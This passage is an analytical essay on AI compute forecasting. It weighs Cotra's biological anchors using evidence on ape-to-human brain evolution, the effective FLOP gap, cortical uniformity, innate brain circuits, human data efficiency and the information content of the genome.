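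### Culture and language

Humans differ from chimpanzees in more than their brains. There are far more humans, and they talk and write, so each generation starts with what earlier ones learned. If this explains most of the gap in what the two species have achieved, then individual ability rose only modestly from ape to human, and our ancestors crossed a one-time threshold after which knowledge could accumulate. Making the brain even larger might not bring a comparable gain.

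Some of the evidence fits this explanation well. Herculano-Houzel estimates that Neanderthals and *Homo heidelbergensis* had 76 to 90 billion neurons, about as many as people today. Farming, science and computers came much later, and none of them required a larger brain. Thousands of people, drawing on the recorded work of others, built nuclear weapons, so comparing these weapons with a chimpanzee's tools greatly exaggerates the difference between a human brain and a chimpanzee's.

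It is hard to separate the effects of culture from those of the brain that makes it possible. Yudkowsky imagined connecting chimpanzees' brains so that one could pass a skill directly to another, and doubted that they would learn linear algebra even in a million years. He accepted that the ability to share knowledge may be a threshold, but doubted that a species as young as ours had already gained nearly all the benefit of crossing it. AI systems could copy a trained mind thousands of times and share skills exactly, which people cannot do.

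Defenders of the culture explanation can answer that the first 1 percent of sharing might matter more than the other 99, because without any sharing a population is limited to what one individual can discover in a lifetime, while a little sharing lets discoveries build up over centuries. Yudkowsky's counterexample was the printing press. It improved sharing long after speech and writing existed, and the industrial revolution that followed brought larger returns than either speech or writing had.

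The culture explanation weakens the argument that a slightly larger model will pull far ahead of a slightly smaller one, since part of the leap from apes to humans came from a threshold that human knowledge has already crossed. But it strengthens another argument for quick progress, because developers can train on text that records much of what people took thousands of years to discover. A model can learn a great deal of this by predicting the next word, which is the shortest-horizon training possible. If accumulated culture explains most of the human advantage, that favours the short-horizon anchor. If the advantage comes instead from people's ability to learn new skills from one another with very little practice, developers still have to produce that ability, and Cotra expected this to take training on long tasks.

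### The effective FLOP gap

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, used the effective FLOP gap to express how far apart partly and fully capable AI are. The gap is the training compute needed for AI that can automate all cognitive tasks, divided by the compute needed for AI that can readily automate 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Better algorithms count as extra compute. His best guess for the gap was 10,000.

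The comparison with apes suggests a much smaller gap. If chimpanzees could not do a fifth of human cognitive work even after training designed for it, and the human brain has three times as many synapses, a model three times larger might be enough to go from a fifth of that work to all of it. A model three times larger usually trains on three times as much data, which makes the gap about 10. It could be smaller still, because people spend at most about twice as long learning as chimpanzees do.

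Davidson chose a larger number mainly because AI does not improve evenly. Computers are already far better than people at tasks that reward memory, speed or huge amounts of practice, so AI may be able to do 20 percent of tasks and still be far from doing the rest. Machines now do most of the work that people did in 1700, which was largely farming, without being close to general intelligence. He also noted that language models seemed likely to need about 10,000 times more training compute to master some tests than others. The ape and IQ comparisons both treat intelligence as a single scale, so this unevenness is a good reason not to rely on them alone.

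The size of the gap strongly affects how much warning a forecaster can expect. Davidson thought effective compute would probably grow at least fivefold a year once AI could do a fifth of cognitive work, and might grow a hundredfold. At those rates, a 10,000-fold gap would take two to six years to cross, and a tenfold gap would take six months to a year and a half.

Tests of AI models cannot settle the size of the gap, partly because the same improvement can look gradual on one test and sudden on another. Suppose a larger model raises the chance of getting each step of a task right from 90 to 99 percent. On one-step questions, the score rises by nine points. On a task with fifty steps in a row, the chance of finishing without a mistake rises from 0.5 to 60 percent. The improvement would look gradual to a researcher who scores single steps but sudden to a company that can sell only finished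 work. Compute isn't a fixed measure of ability either, since DeepMind's Chinchilla outscored Gopher with the same training compute.

### Why larger brains did not evolve sooner

If tripling an ape's brain produces a person, natural selection should have done it much earlier, because the genetic change does not seem difficult. According to *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor*, the human brain is large mainly because changes in how a few regulatory genes behave keep it growing at the fetal rate into early infancy. Large brains have also evolved separately in most groups of mammals. An easy change with an enormous benefit should not take tens of millions of years to evolve, so perhaps the benefit was small.

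Herculano-Houzel's answer is that the extra neurons need too much energy. Brains use about 6 kilocalories a day for every billion neurons, in mice and people alike, so the human brain needs about 516 a day, a quarter of the body's total. An extra 60 billion neurons would have required 360 more kilocalories a day for a hominid ancestor the size of an orangutan. Great apes already spend much of the day feeding, and she thought they probably could not find that much more on their diet. She suggested that cooking removed the limit, because cooked food provides more energy and takes far less time to eat.

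The energy limit was not absolute, though. By her own estimates, hominids had gone from around 30 billion neurons to 62 billion by the time of *Homo erectus*, and she credited the later growth to cooking. The earlier neurons must have been useful enough to justify the energy they used, even on a raw diet. If energy was the main obstacle, it mostly delayed the change.

Birth may also limit brain size, because a baby's head must fit through its mother's pelvis. Yudkowsky thought this could explain why nobody has a head three times the normal size, but not why heads aren't any larger than they are. Some people have unusually large heads without their mothers having died in childbirth, and Neanderthals may have had larger brains than ours.

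Both replies separate how much a larger brain adds to ability from how much it adds to the number of surviving children. Natural selection responds only to the second, and a much cleverer ape might have starved. Developers do not face the same constraints. 360 kilocalories a day is about 17 watts, which is trivial for a data centre, and chip size is not limited by the width of a pelvis. The objection therefore does little to weaken the view that gains are easy, but the replies add no evidence for that view.

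### The computation between apes and people

The evolution anchor counts the computation done by every animal since the first neurons. A developer whose model already had the abilities of an ape would need to repeat only the last, much smaller part of evolution's search. Suppose the human and chimpanzee lines separated about 7 million years ago, that between 10,000 and 100,000 of our ancestors were alive at any moment, and that each brain performed at most 1e15 FLOP per second.

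- Time: 7 million years ≈ 2e14 seconds.
- Computation at any moment: 1e4 to 1e5 brains × 1e15 FLOP per second = 1e19 to 1e20 FLOP per second.
- Total: about 2e33 to 2e34 FLOP.

This total is 5 million to 50 million times smaller than the evolution anchor's 1e41 and is close to the medians of the genome and medium-horizon anchors. The population figures are rough, but a tenfold error in them would change the total by only one order of magnitude. Using the smaller brains of early hominids would reduce it by a factor of three at most.

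The calculation helps only if AI already has what apes had. Cotra estimated that the models of 2020 fell well short even of mice, so a developer starting from them would still have most of mammalian evolution to repeat. Language models have since learned to do many things that no ape can, such as writing programs, but they acquired their abilities in a different order from animals. Apes could climb, judge what other animals would do and learn from a few attempts long before any hominid spoke, whereas models learned language first, from text that people had written. Yudkowsky compared human intelligence to icing on a cake that apes already had, and argued that someone who could make the cake should not struggle with the icing. Language models have many of the abilities that humans added, but it is less clear whether they have the ones that apes already had.

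Developers would also have to search at least as efficiently as natural selection did. The compute estimate for the last step might be too low, because only planets where that step succeeded have anyone to make the estimate. An estimate for the whole of evolution might be too low for the same reason.

Suppose a forecaster sees a 50 percent chance that AI has the relevant abilities of apes, and a 50 percent chance that developers can match natural selection's efficiency from there. If these are independent, there is a 25 percent chance that about 2e34 FLOP is enough for this reason alone. Cotra put a combined 35 percent on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and the possibility that no anchor is high enough. Moving a quarter of that weight to the genome and medium-horizon anchors shifts about 9 points and reduces the evolution anchor from 10 percent to 7.5. A forecaster who is nearly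 sure of both assumptions would cut the evolution anchor's weight almost to nothing.

### Missing profits and the lifetime anchor

Cotra counted AI's low revenue in 2020 as evidence against the lifetime anchor, arguing that a technology about to transform the economy should already be changing it. That argument depends on the size of the gap between partly and fully capable AI.

The lifetime anchor's median requirement is 1e28 FLOP. If that is right and the gap is 10,000, AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work would have needed only 1e24 FLOP, which cost about $10 million in 2020. Several companies could have paid that, so the absence of such a system counts against the anchor. If the gap is 10, the same system would have needed 1e27 FLOP, or $10 billion. Nobody was spending close to that on one training run, so such a system would not have existed whether or not the anchor was right.

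A forecaster who believes in abrupt gains should therefore treat the missing profits as weaker evidence against the lifetime anchor and give it somewhat more than Cotra's 5 percent. Her separate reduction for amounts of compute that companies could already afford still applies, because it concerns the finished system and not its less capable predecessors. Her main objection, that models need far more experience than people do, also still applies, because abrupt gains do not explain how a model could learn as much as a person does from one lifetime of data.

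### If each gain costs more than the last

If each gain in ability takes much more compute than the last, the higher anchors deserve more weight. Suppose that four equal steps in ability separated the language models of 2020, which took about 1e23 FLOP to train, from human-level AI. If each step multiplies training compute by ten, human-level AI requires 1e27 FLOP, near the lifetime median. If each step multiplies it by a thousand, the requirement is 1e35, a little above the medium-horizon median, and at 30,000 it is nearly 1e41, the evolution anchor. The number of steps is invented, and two steps would give much lower figures, so a forecaster also needs some estimate of how far AI has to go.

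Davidson's model also links slow progress near human level to the high-compute anchors. He found it hard to get more than ten years between AI that can do a fifth of cognitive work and AI that can do all of it, unless full automation would have taken at least 1e38 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That figure is the median of the long-horizon anchor, so someone who expects the transition to take more than ten years should give that anchor much more weight than Cotra's 15 percent.

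How much weight the evolution anchor deserves depends on which stage of developing intelligence is hardest. If it is the step from apes to people, natural selection made that step with about 2e34 FLOP, so a developer who already had ape-level AI would need evolution's 1e41 only if human researchers searched millions of times less efficiently than natural selection did. The evolution anchor deserves the most weight if the abilities animals developed before apes take the most compute to develop and present methods have not reproduced them.

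## Whether the brain is one general learner or many evolved parts

The lifetime anchor looks more plausible if adult ability comes mostly from one fairly simple learning procedure than if it rests on many specialised circuits that natural selection tuned one at a time. Knowing what people are born with helps in judging between these views.

Three kinds of thing can be inborn, and a developer needs different resources to reproduce each. The first is wiring, the connections that are useful before the animal has any experience. A brain with inborn wiring is like a partly trained network, so a developer who starts from random parameters has to do the equivalent of that earlier training. The second is the learning rule, which determines how connections change with experience. Once somebody knows the rule, using it takes no extra compute. The third is drives and rewards, such as hunger, pain or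 an interest in faces, which determine what animals try to learn. A developer might write these by hand or replace them with people's judgements.

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, gives different answers for different parts of the brain in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026). He thinks that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, including the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep region that helps to select actions. Like an untrained network, these parts at first produce signals that are no more useful to the animal than random ones. The hypothalamus and brainstem, at the base of the brain, work from birth. Genes still set the cortex's learning rule, its large-scale layout and settings such as how fast each area learns, so Byrnes does not consider it a blank slate.

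### Evidence for a general learner

Most of the cortex has six layers of cells, whether the area handles sight, touch or planning. The cortical uniformity hypothesis holds that every area runs roughly the same algorithm and that areas differ mainly in what they connect to. *Prediction of future input explains lateral connectivity in primary visual cortex* (2025) notes that many areas share the same patterns of connection between layers and cell types. It also describes a model network that was built to predict its own future input and developed connections resembling those in the visual cortex of mice. Language models learn from a similar objective.

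Byrnes argues that uniform circuitry makes learning from scratch very likely, because one circuit could hardly produce vision, speech and planning unless each area had learned something different. Similarly, one network design can learn to produce text, images or music.

The cortex is not completely uniform, though. The standard wiring diagram comes from the visual cortex of cats, and whether it applies to other species is an open question, according to *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* (2026). *Distribution of calbindin-positive neurons across areas and layers* reports that the density of one type of neuron varies about sixfold between cortical areas in marmosets, which are small monkeys. *Intrinsic neuronal diversity as a substrate for cortical area specialization* (2026) reports that some inhibitory neurons in the primate prefrontal cortex fire in bursts, unlike their counterparts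 in the primary visual cortex. It also notes that much of the evidence for uniformity comes from mice, whose cortical areas differ less.

Byrnes compares such differences to one learning algorithm with different settings in different places. He notes that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex, which would be strange if the two ran unrelated algorithms. Different settings account well for a sixfold difference in density, but less well for neurons that behave differently. Even if he is right, a developer might have to find good settings for many areas, and one widely used map of the human cortex has 180 areas.

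Experiments on ferrets tested whether a brain area's input determines what it does. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) removed the normal inputs to the auditory part of newborn ferrets' thalamus, which relays signals from the senses to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into that part instead, so the auditory cortex developed while receiving visual input. The researchers later showed the animals striped patterns at different angles and imaged the resulting activity. In a normal visual cortex, each cell prefers stripes at a particular angle, and cells with similar preferences sit together in an orderly map.

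Cells in the auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets were as sharply tuned to angle as cells in the visual cortex of three normal ones. They formed a map of angles, but it was less orderly, with a quarter as many points where all the angles meet. The long-range connections were partway between those of normal auditory and visual cortex. So the input shaped the area's function a great deal, but the area kept some of its original character.

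In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer reject the usual lesson from such cases, that cortex can take on almost any job. They discuss a later experiment in which rewired ferrets learned to respond differently to lights and sounds. When the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the animals could still detect sounds but mostly failed to detect lights. Makin and Krakauer argue that detecting a light takes only a generic computation that visual and auditory cortex both already perform, and that the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently, might not have managed it. The ferrets could also tell apart stripes of different widths, though less sharply than with normal vision, so the rewired area did more than detect light.

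Makin and Krakauer's explanation supports much of the general-learner view. If hearing and vision areas perform the same operations on any input, a developer who finds those operations can use them for both. They disagree with the general view mainly about how far this extends, because they think genes largely fix the organisation of the cortex and experience only fine-tunes it.

They also doubt a popular example from people born blind, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read braille. In one experiment, magnetic pulses over the visual cortex doubled blind readers' errors and disrupted reading more than pulses over the brain's touch area did. That would be odd if the visual cortex had only taken over part of the work of touch. Later studies found the activity mostly in higher visual areas, some of which may respond to touch in sighted people too. Blind people may therefore strengthen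 connections that everyone has.

### Recovery from early brain damage

In most adults, language depends mainly on the left side of the brain, and damage there often impairs it permanently. Infants recover much better from such damage. *Functional partitioning of sentence processing and emotional prosody* describes people who had a large stroke on the left side in infancy. Many years later, they did well on tests of word structure and of simple and complex sentences. When they listened to sentences, brain scans showed activity in right-hemisphere areas that mirror the usual language areas on the left.

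This is good evidence that the left side has no unique inborn language circuit that people cannot do without. It doesn't show that any patch of cortex could have taken over language, because language moved to the mirror image of its usual place. Makin and Krakauer point out that the right side already responds to language in healthy people, so recovery may not require it to gain a new ability. But that response could be learned, since both sides receive speech input from birth. *Precision fMRI reveals that the language network exhibits adult-like left-hemispheric lateralization* finds language already concentrated on the left by age four, but concludes that the two sides are equally able to take it on early in life.

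Recovery also has drawbacks. *The long-term negative impact of childhood stroke on language* (2024) reports that children who had strokes around birth often score lower on language tests well into middle childhood, though epilepsy explains much of the difference. In *Language and developmental plasticity after perinatal stroke*, Newport, Seydell-Greenwald and colleagues (2022) found that language in the right hemisphere stays somewhat separate from emotion processing there. They suggest that each function works best with its own brain area.

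Surgery for severe epilepsy provides another test, because surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect much of one hemisphere. For *Morphometrics of the preserved post-surgical hemisphere in pediatric drug-resistant epilepsy*, Granovetter, Maallo and colleagues (2026) scanned 32 young patients and 51 healthy people of similar age. Patients who had surgery on the left had less grey matter in the untouched right hemisphere than the healthy group, while patients who had surgery on the right had no such reduction in the left hemisphere. The researchers suggest that language moving to the right hemisphere might explain the difference, but they measured only anatomy. *Cross-sectional and longitudinal changes in category-selectivity in visual cortex* (2024) examined function after similar operations. Some areas had moved, notably the one that recognises written words, but the information they carried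 was mostly similar to that in healthy people.

### Evidence for evolved parts

Animals can do useful things before they have had time to learn them. A mouse's brainstem contains a circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects directly to another that makes the mouse run. The superior colliculus, also in the brainstem, is a separate visual system that picks out movement, threats and faces without relying on the cortex.

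Such behaviour counts against learning from scratch in the cortex only if the cortex produces it, and Byrnes cites a 2023 review for the claim that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face or limbs at birth. It gains this control over the first year and beyond. Evidence from slightly older babies is harder to interpret, because a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Even findings about newborns can mislead. Researchers have argued for decades over whether newborns who stick out their tongues at an adult are imitating, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make them do it.

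The clearest specialisation lies outside the cortex. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist formerly at Google DeepMind and now head of Convergent Research, reviewed the evidence in *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an article in Asterisk. A 2023 survey of the mouse brain found a disproportionate share of its cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Other laboratories have traced circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant or control mating. Marblestone expects many cell types where genes specify exactly which neuron connects to which, because cells need different chemical labels to find their partners. A general learner needs fewer types, since experience does most of the detailed wiring. But cell-type counts are only indirect evidence of what the cells compute.

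Maps in the cortex are fairly consistent from person to person, which also suggests inborn organisation. Makin and Krakauer say that the body map in the areas for touch and movement is largely in place by birth. The map also seems to remain stable in adults. *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation* (2025) followed three adults from before they lost an arm until up to five years afterwards. The areas that responded when they moved the hand, or later tried to move the missing one, hardly changed, and the neighbouring lip area did not expand into them. But because the study followed only adults, it doesn't show that the map is inborn, since a network that had learned its map in childhood might keep it just as well.

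The evidence from babies is more mixed. According to *Precision Functional Mapping of the Individual Human Brain Near Birth* (2025), newborns already have distinct cortical areas, but their arrangement differs from one baby to another. It was no more consistent in areas for sensing and movement than in those for more abstract processing. This could reflect an inborn layout with individual variation, or a layout partly formed by activity in the womb. Either way, a map of where brain activity occurs doesn't establish whether the circuits there contain any knowledge yet.

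Byrnes has one argument that doesn't depend on behaviour. The cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, which seem to mix incoming signals at random on a small scale. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of a similar structure. If the mixing is random, genes can't prepare the next stage to interpret the result, so that stage has to learn. The argument is strongest for the cerebellum, which people can live without, and in the cortex it applies only to areas that have such cells.

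### How inborn drives could guide a general learner

Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, which consists of the hypothalamus, brainstem and a few related regions. The steering subsystem supplies rewards and other signals that determine what the rest of the brain learns. This raises the question of how people come to feel ashamed of embarrassing themselves in front of an admired colleague, since natural selection could not have built in a circuit for recognising colleagues.

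His answer is that some circuits learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. Suppose a child flinches whenever something small and dark scuttles towards her. One group of neurons learns to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex is representing. After a while the word "spider" is enough to set off the flinch, although the inborn circuit can detect only small, dark, moving things. In this way, simple inborn reactions come to apply to ideas that nobody had when the reactions evolved.

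Marblestone finds this persuasive. In December 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, that AI researchers had neglected rewards. Language models mostly learn from one simple objective, predicting the next word, but he suspects that evolution built many objectives for different brain areas, which switch on at different ages. For example, young songbirds memorise an adult's song and then practise it thousands of times, while dopamine neurons signal whether each note came closer to the remembered one. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals.

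Byrnes expects opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains many inborn modules, and from people who describe evolution as pretraining. He is confident mainly because assuming a learned cortex has helped him explain a wide range of facts, a reason that is hard for anyone else to check. Marblestone grants that the theory is far from validated in its details, and says that testing it would take large brain-mapping projects. He told Patel that nobody knows what objective the cortex learns from, or whether its learning rule resembles backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter of an artificial network.

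### How much data a person needs

People seem to learn from far less data than language models do, which might mean that evolution gave them a large head start. But the comparison depends on what counts as data. If only words count, a person who listens or reads for four hours a day at three words a second takes in about 500 million words, or 700 million tokens, by age 32. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 2,000 times as many.

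All of a person's senses together deliver roughly a million bits a second, or 1e15 bits over the same billion seconds. A token carries at most about 15 bits, so Chinchilla's training data held at most about 2e13 bits, a fiftieth as much.

| What counts as data | Person by age 32 | Chinchilla | Who had more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 7e8 tokens | 1.4e12 tokens | Chinchilla, 2,000 times |
| All input, in bits | 1e15 | 2e13 | The person, 50 times |

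People learn from so few words that their ability needs some explanation, such as inborn knowledge or a much better learning rule. But if we count all the bits that reach them through their senses, they have plenty of data and may be no more efficient than a machine. Either count can mislead. Most of what the eyes send is redundant, because one moment looks much like the last, while text is a compressed record of what other people found worth writing down. Helen Keller lost most of her sensory input when she lost her sight and hearing at nineteen months, yet she became a successful author. On the other hand, children may learn words quickly because they already know from seeing and touching what the words refer to.

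The two counts also give different data shortfalls for a brain-sized network, which would need 6e15 tokens at Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters. A person's lifetime of words is nearly ten million times too small, but a lifetime of sensory input, at 15 bits per token, is only about ninety times too small. Training the network on a lifetime of sensory input by ordinary methods would take about 1e29 FLOP, ten times Cotra's lifetime median and a hundredth of her short-horizon median.

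People learn from far fewer words than Chinchilla did, but that also doesn't prove that they learn with less compute. Chinchilla's training took about 6e23 FLOP, while a brain performs about 1e24 in 32 years. The two are nearly equal because the brain does more than 3,000 times as much computation for each word it hears or reads. People may get more from each word by thinking about it for longer.

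Evolution may also give the brain a head start in learning. Midler and Vazquez (2026) tested this idea on small artificial networks in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*. In each generation, they let every network learn a task by gradient descent, picked the best learners, and bred the next generation from the parameters those networks had before training, which rewarded the ability to learn the task. After 4,000 generations, a network needed 148 passes of training to learn a set of facts about plants and animals, compared with 1,597 for one with no evolutionary history.

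That elevenfold saving came after thousands of generations of training, so evolving the starting point must have taken far more compute than one network saved by using it. Similarly, the evolution anchor could be right even though each person learns quickly. But the networks inherited every parameter directly, while human DNA holds far too little information to list a brain's connections. The journal's editors also rated the evidence incomplete.

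### What this does to the weights

A forecaster who thinks the brain is mostly one simple learner should give the lifetime anchor more weight than Cotra's 5 percent. Even if developers needed ten to a hundred training runs, each at that anchor's median of 1e28 FLOP, to get the settings right, the total would be 1e29 to 1e30 FLOP, below the short-horizon anchor's median.

How far to raise the weight depends on whether researchers can find the learning algorithm soon enough. Cotra's weights allow for only a few years of work after 2020, so a method that takes longer to find doesn't count. Byrnes says that working out how the learning parts of the brain operate could take five years or a hundred. Suppose a forecaster is 60 percent sure that the learner is simple, and gives even odds that researchers will find it within twenty years. If the chance of success is the same each year, researchers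 have a 16 percent chance of finding it within five. The probability that the learner is simple and is found in that time is then about 10 percent, so even a fairly firm belief in a general learner only doubles the weight.

If the discovery comes later, the forecast should treat it as a sudden improvement in algorithms. On Cotra's trends, the lifetime anchor's compute becomes affordable in about 2028. After that, the date would depend on when somebody has the right idea, which compute trends can't predict. Failing to find the learner wouldn't make the higher anchors more likely either, because developers would go on training networks by gradient descent, which the three neural network anchors already describe.

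If the cortex has rich evolved structure, the higher anchors deserve more weight. Gradient descent might recreate that structure if the model trained on long-horizon tasks, which would favour the long-horizon anchor. The evolution anchor deserves more weight mainly if gradient descent can't find such structure and developers have to search for it as natural selection did.

The best evidence for specialised circuits, however, comes from the hypothalamus and brainstem, and an AI that does remote work doesn't need to flinch, mate or look for food. Those circuits should affect the anchor weights much less than their number suggests. Inborn rewards that make children curious, or attentive to people who can teach them, are harder to dismiss. If human feedback can't replace them, developers may have to try many sets of rewards, and testing each set could take a full lifetime of training. At 1e28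 FLOP per try, ten thousand tries would take 1e32 FLOP and a million would take 1e34, in the range of the short-horizon, genome and medium-horizon anchors. Testing rewards on smaller models first would reduce those totals.

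## What the size of the genome implies

Whether natural selection mainly supplied wiring, a learning rule or a set of rewards, the instructions had to fit in the genome. Cotra's genome anchor uses this limit to estimate how much compute a developer needs. The limit is well established, but deriving an amount of compute from it is harder.

### How much information the genome holds

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, each with one of four possible values. Each base pair therefore holds 2 bits, for a total of about 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. (People have two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the copies are nearly identical.) Cotra used this figure without adjustment, and noted that a more careful estimate would account for how much of the genome affects the relevant parts of brain development.

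Much of the genome may do nothing useful. ENCODE, an international project that catalogues the working parts of human DNA, assigned a biochemical function to 80 percent of it. According to *The Case for Junk DNA*, critics soon replied that ENCODE's definition of function was extremely loose. A stretch of DNA counted if, for example, a cell copied it into RNA or certain proteins attached to it, and some of this happens by accident. *Genomic indicators of gene function* describes a stricter definition, under which the activity must also affect survival or reproduction.

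In *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* (2014), Rands, Meader and colleagues looked for DNA that meets the stricter definition. Mutations that insert or delete DNA accumulate at random where they do no harm. Harmful ones tend to disappear because the animals that carry them leave fewer offspring. They compared the genomes of pairs of mammals, such as people and horses, and found more long stretches without insertions or deletions than chance would produce. They estimated that natural selection is now preserving 8.2 percent of human DNA.

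Later estimates are similar or a little higher. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, reports at least 11.6 percent, based on a comparison of 240 mammals. The project behind that comparison also checked 15.6 million sites where gene-regulating proteins attach, and 88 percent showed no sign of preservation. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* estimates that mutations are harmful at about 9 percent of the bases that don't code for proteins.

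A forecaster should use the lower figures. If changing a piece of DNA does not affect an animal's survival or reproduction, natural selection cannot have stored information there. Comparisons between species can miss DNA that became useful only recently, but that is unlikely to explain a tenfold gap.

Only some of the preserved DNA concerns the brain, and the share depends on what one counts. According to *Limbic Expression of mRNA Coding for Chemoreceptors in Human Brain*, 74 percent of protein-coding genes are active in the brain, but only 1,460 of 19,613, about 7 percent, are more active there than elsewhere. Using a stricter test, Sjöstedt, Fagerberg and colleagues (2015) found in *Defining the Human Brain Proteome Using Transcriptomics and Antibody-Based Profiling* that 571 genes, about 3 percent, are at least five times as active in the brain as in other tissues.

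The table applies these shares to the 8.2 percent and shows how Cotra's median for the genome anchor would change if each size replaced her 750 megabytes.

| What counts | Size | Genome anchor's median |
|---|---|---|
| All human DNA | 750 MB | 3e33 FLOP |
| DNA with biochemical activity (80%) | 600 MB | 2.5e33 FLOP |
| DNA that natural selection preserves (8.2%) | 63 MB | 4e32 FLOP |
| Preserved DNA × share of genes active in the brain | 47 MB | 3e32 FLOP |
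| Preserved DNA × share of genes more active in the brain | 5 MB | 5e31 FLOP |
| Preserved DNA × share of genes at least five times as active in the brain | 2 MB | 3e31 FLOP |

The last three rows are rough because they treat a share of genes as if it were a share of DNA. Much preserved DNA lies outside genes and controls when genes switch on, and a stretch that matters only in the brain can control a gene that the whole body uses. The 47 megabytes probably include too much, since neurons need many genes just to stay alive and a computer doesn't need those. Depending on the row, the genome anchor's median falls by one or two orders of magnitude, towards the short-horizon anchor.

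Listing the brain's connections would take far more storage than any of these figures. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, so identifying the neuron at the other end of a connection takes about 36 bits. Listing 1e14 connections would take about 450 terabytes, 600,000 times the size of the whole genome, and 1e15 would take ten times as much. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, contrast this with a worm that has 302 neurons. A complete grid of the worm's possible connections takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome holds about 200 million bits, so its DNA could in principle list every connection.

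Human DNA is too small to specify every connection in the brain, so it has to hold rules for growing one. A rule such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours" fits in a few bytes and can wire a grid of any size. Genes can also give cells chemical labels that determine which cells connect, or repeat one small circuit throughout a region. Experience then changes the wiring. But a lifetime of sensory input, about 1e15 bits, is also too little to specify every connection, so much of the exact wiring is probably arbitrary.

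### Compressing a network into a small genome

Simple rules can wire a grid, but a spider's wiring must let it build a web without learning how. Shuvaev, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and their colleagues at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory tested whether a small set of rules could also produce a network that does something useful before it has learned anything.

The experiment used two artificial networks. The larger one represents the brain and performs a task such as recognising handwritten digits. The smaller one represents the genome. It receives labels for two neurons in the larger network and calculates how strong the connection between them should be. Running it on every pair of neurons sets all the connection strengths in the larger network, much as an embryo grows a brain from DNA.

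To find a good small network, the researchers repeated three steps 500 times. They trained the larger network for a while, trained the smaller one to reproduce the larger one's connections, and then used the smaller one's output as the larger one's new starting point. For tasks with deeper networks, which otherwise failed to train, they gradually increased the smaller network's influence.

| Task | Parameters in the larger network | Compression | Correct before learning | Correct after ordinary training, uncompressed |
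|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 322 times | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 636,000 | 1,038 times | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 1.4 million | 92 times | 76% | 89% |

An untrained network with random connections gets about 10 percent on either task. The method also worked on video games. A network for the shooting game *BeamRider* kept almost all of its skill at 492-fold compression and still did well at about 3,500-fold.

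On the photographs, a compressed network started at a higher score than an ordinary one, but then improved along the same curve rather than learning faster. The benefits were clearer when the researchers trained a simulated animal to run. Ordinary networks often learned to tumble or slide on their backs, while the compressed ones ran normally. When the researchers increased gravity by half, the compressed networks adapted much faster. But a network compressed on handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from nothing.

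The results are good evidence that a short description can produce a capable network, but a brain needs hundreds of times more compression than the best of them achieved. Shuvaev and colleagues argue that their method should do better on larger networks, because the smallest possible genome grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. They did not test anything close to brain size.

The experiments also support the genome anchor less than they may appear to, because finding the compact description took a lot of compute. The researchers had to train the full-sized network repeatedly, using about 83 passes through the training images for the digits, compared with about 20 for ordinary training, and 5,000 passes for the photographs. The method also uses the trained connections to update the genome. Animals don't pass on what they have learned, so natural selection would have found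 the same genome more slowly. Midler and Vazquez make the same criticism of this kind of experiment.

*Activity-Dependent Plasticity in Morphogenetically-Grown Recurrent Networks* (2026) reports a similar pattern in networks grown from a compact genome by simulated development. These networks had an 8.4-fold advantage in competence over randomly wired ones. Learning improved them further, though the wiring still mattered most. Only 65 of the random networks were competent, and the two groups also differed in connection strength.

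### Two readings of the genome anchor

On the strict reading of the genome anchor, researchers would find a design as compact as the genome, in which about 7.5e8 parameters determine everything about a brain-sized model. Cotra was sceptical of this for three reasons.

- The design would be closer to ordinary programming than to machine learning. Researchers can train an ordinary network without understanding how a brain works, because it has so many adjustable parts. Removing all but one in a million of those parts would mean knowing much more about what the remaining ones should do.
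- A compact design would save a great deal of compute on language, games and images too, so researchers would probably already use one if it were easy to find. They would have to work out how DNA codes for a brain, or invent something as good without knowing how DNA does it.
- Gradient descent might search such a design badly. If a small change to one parameter alters millions of connections at once, training might need many more attempts than it does for ordinary networks.

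Cotra preferred the loose reading, in which the developer trains an ordinary network with 3e14 parameters and the genome's size indicates only how many of the lessons must last for years. She suggested that the genome's small size may be a sign that there is relatively little to learn over such long periods.

As a rough check on the loose reading, her formula gives about 6.5e14 attempts for an ordinary network of that size and about 2e10 for 7.5e8 parameters. So one attempt in 30,000 would last five years and the others could last a second or so, for an average of about an hour and a half. That is within the range of the medium-horizon anchor. The loose reading is therefore mostly an argument for a medium horizon, and a forecaster who accepts it should not count it as independent support for both anchors.

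### The mouse test

Cotra's main evidence against both readings was that nobody in 2020 had a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game about as fast as a person. She estimated that training one would cost about $200 million as an ordinary network, but only $2.25 million on the genome view, since a mouse has about as much DNA as a person. Using the same formula for both estimates raises the second to nearly $80 million.

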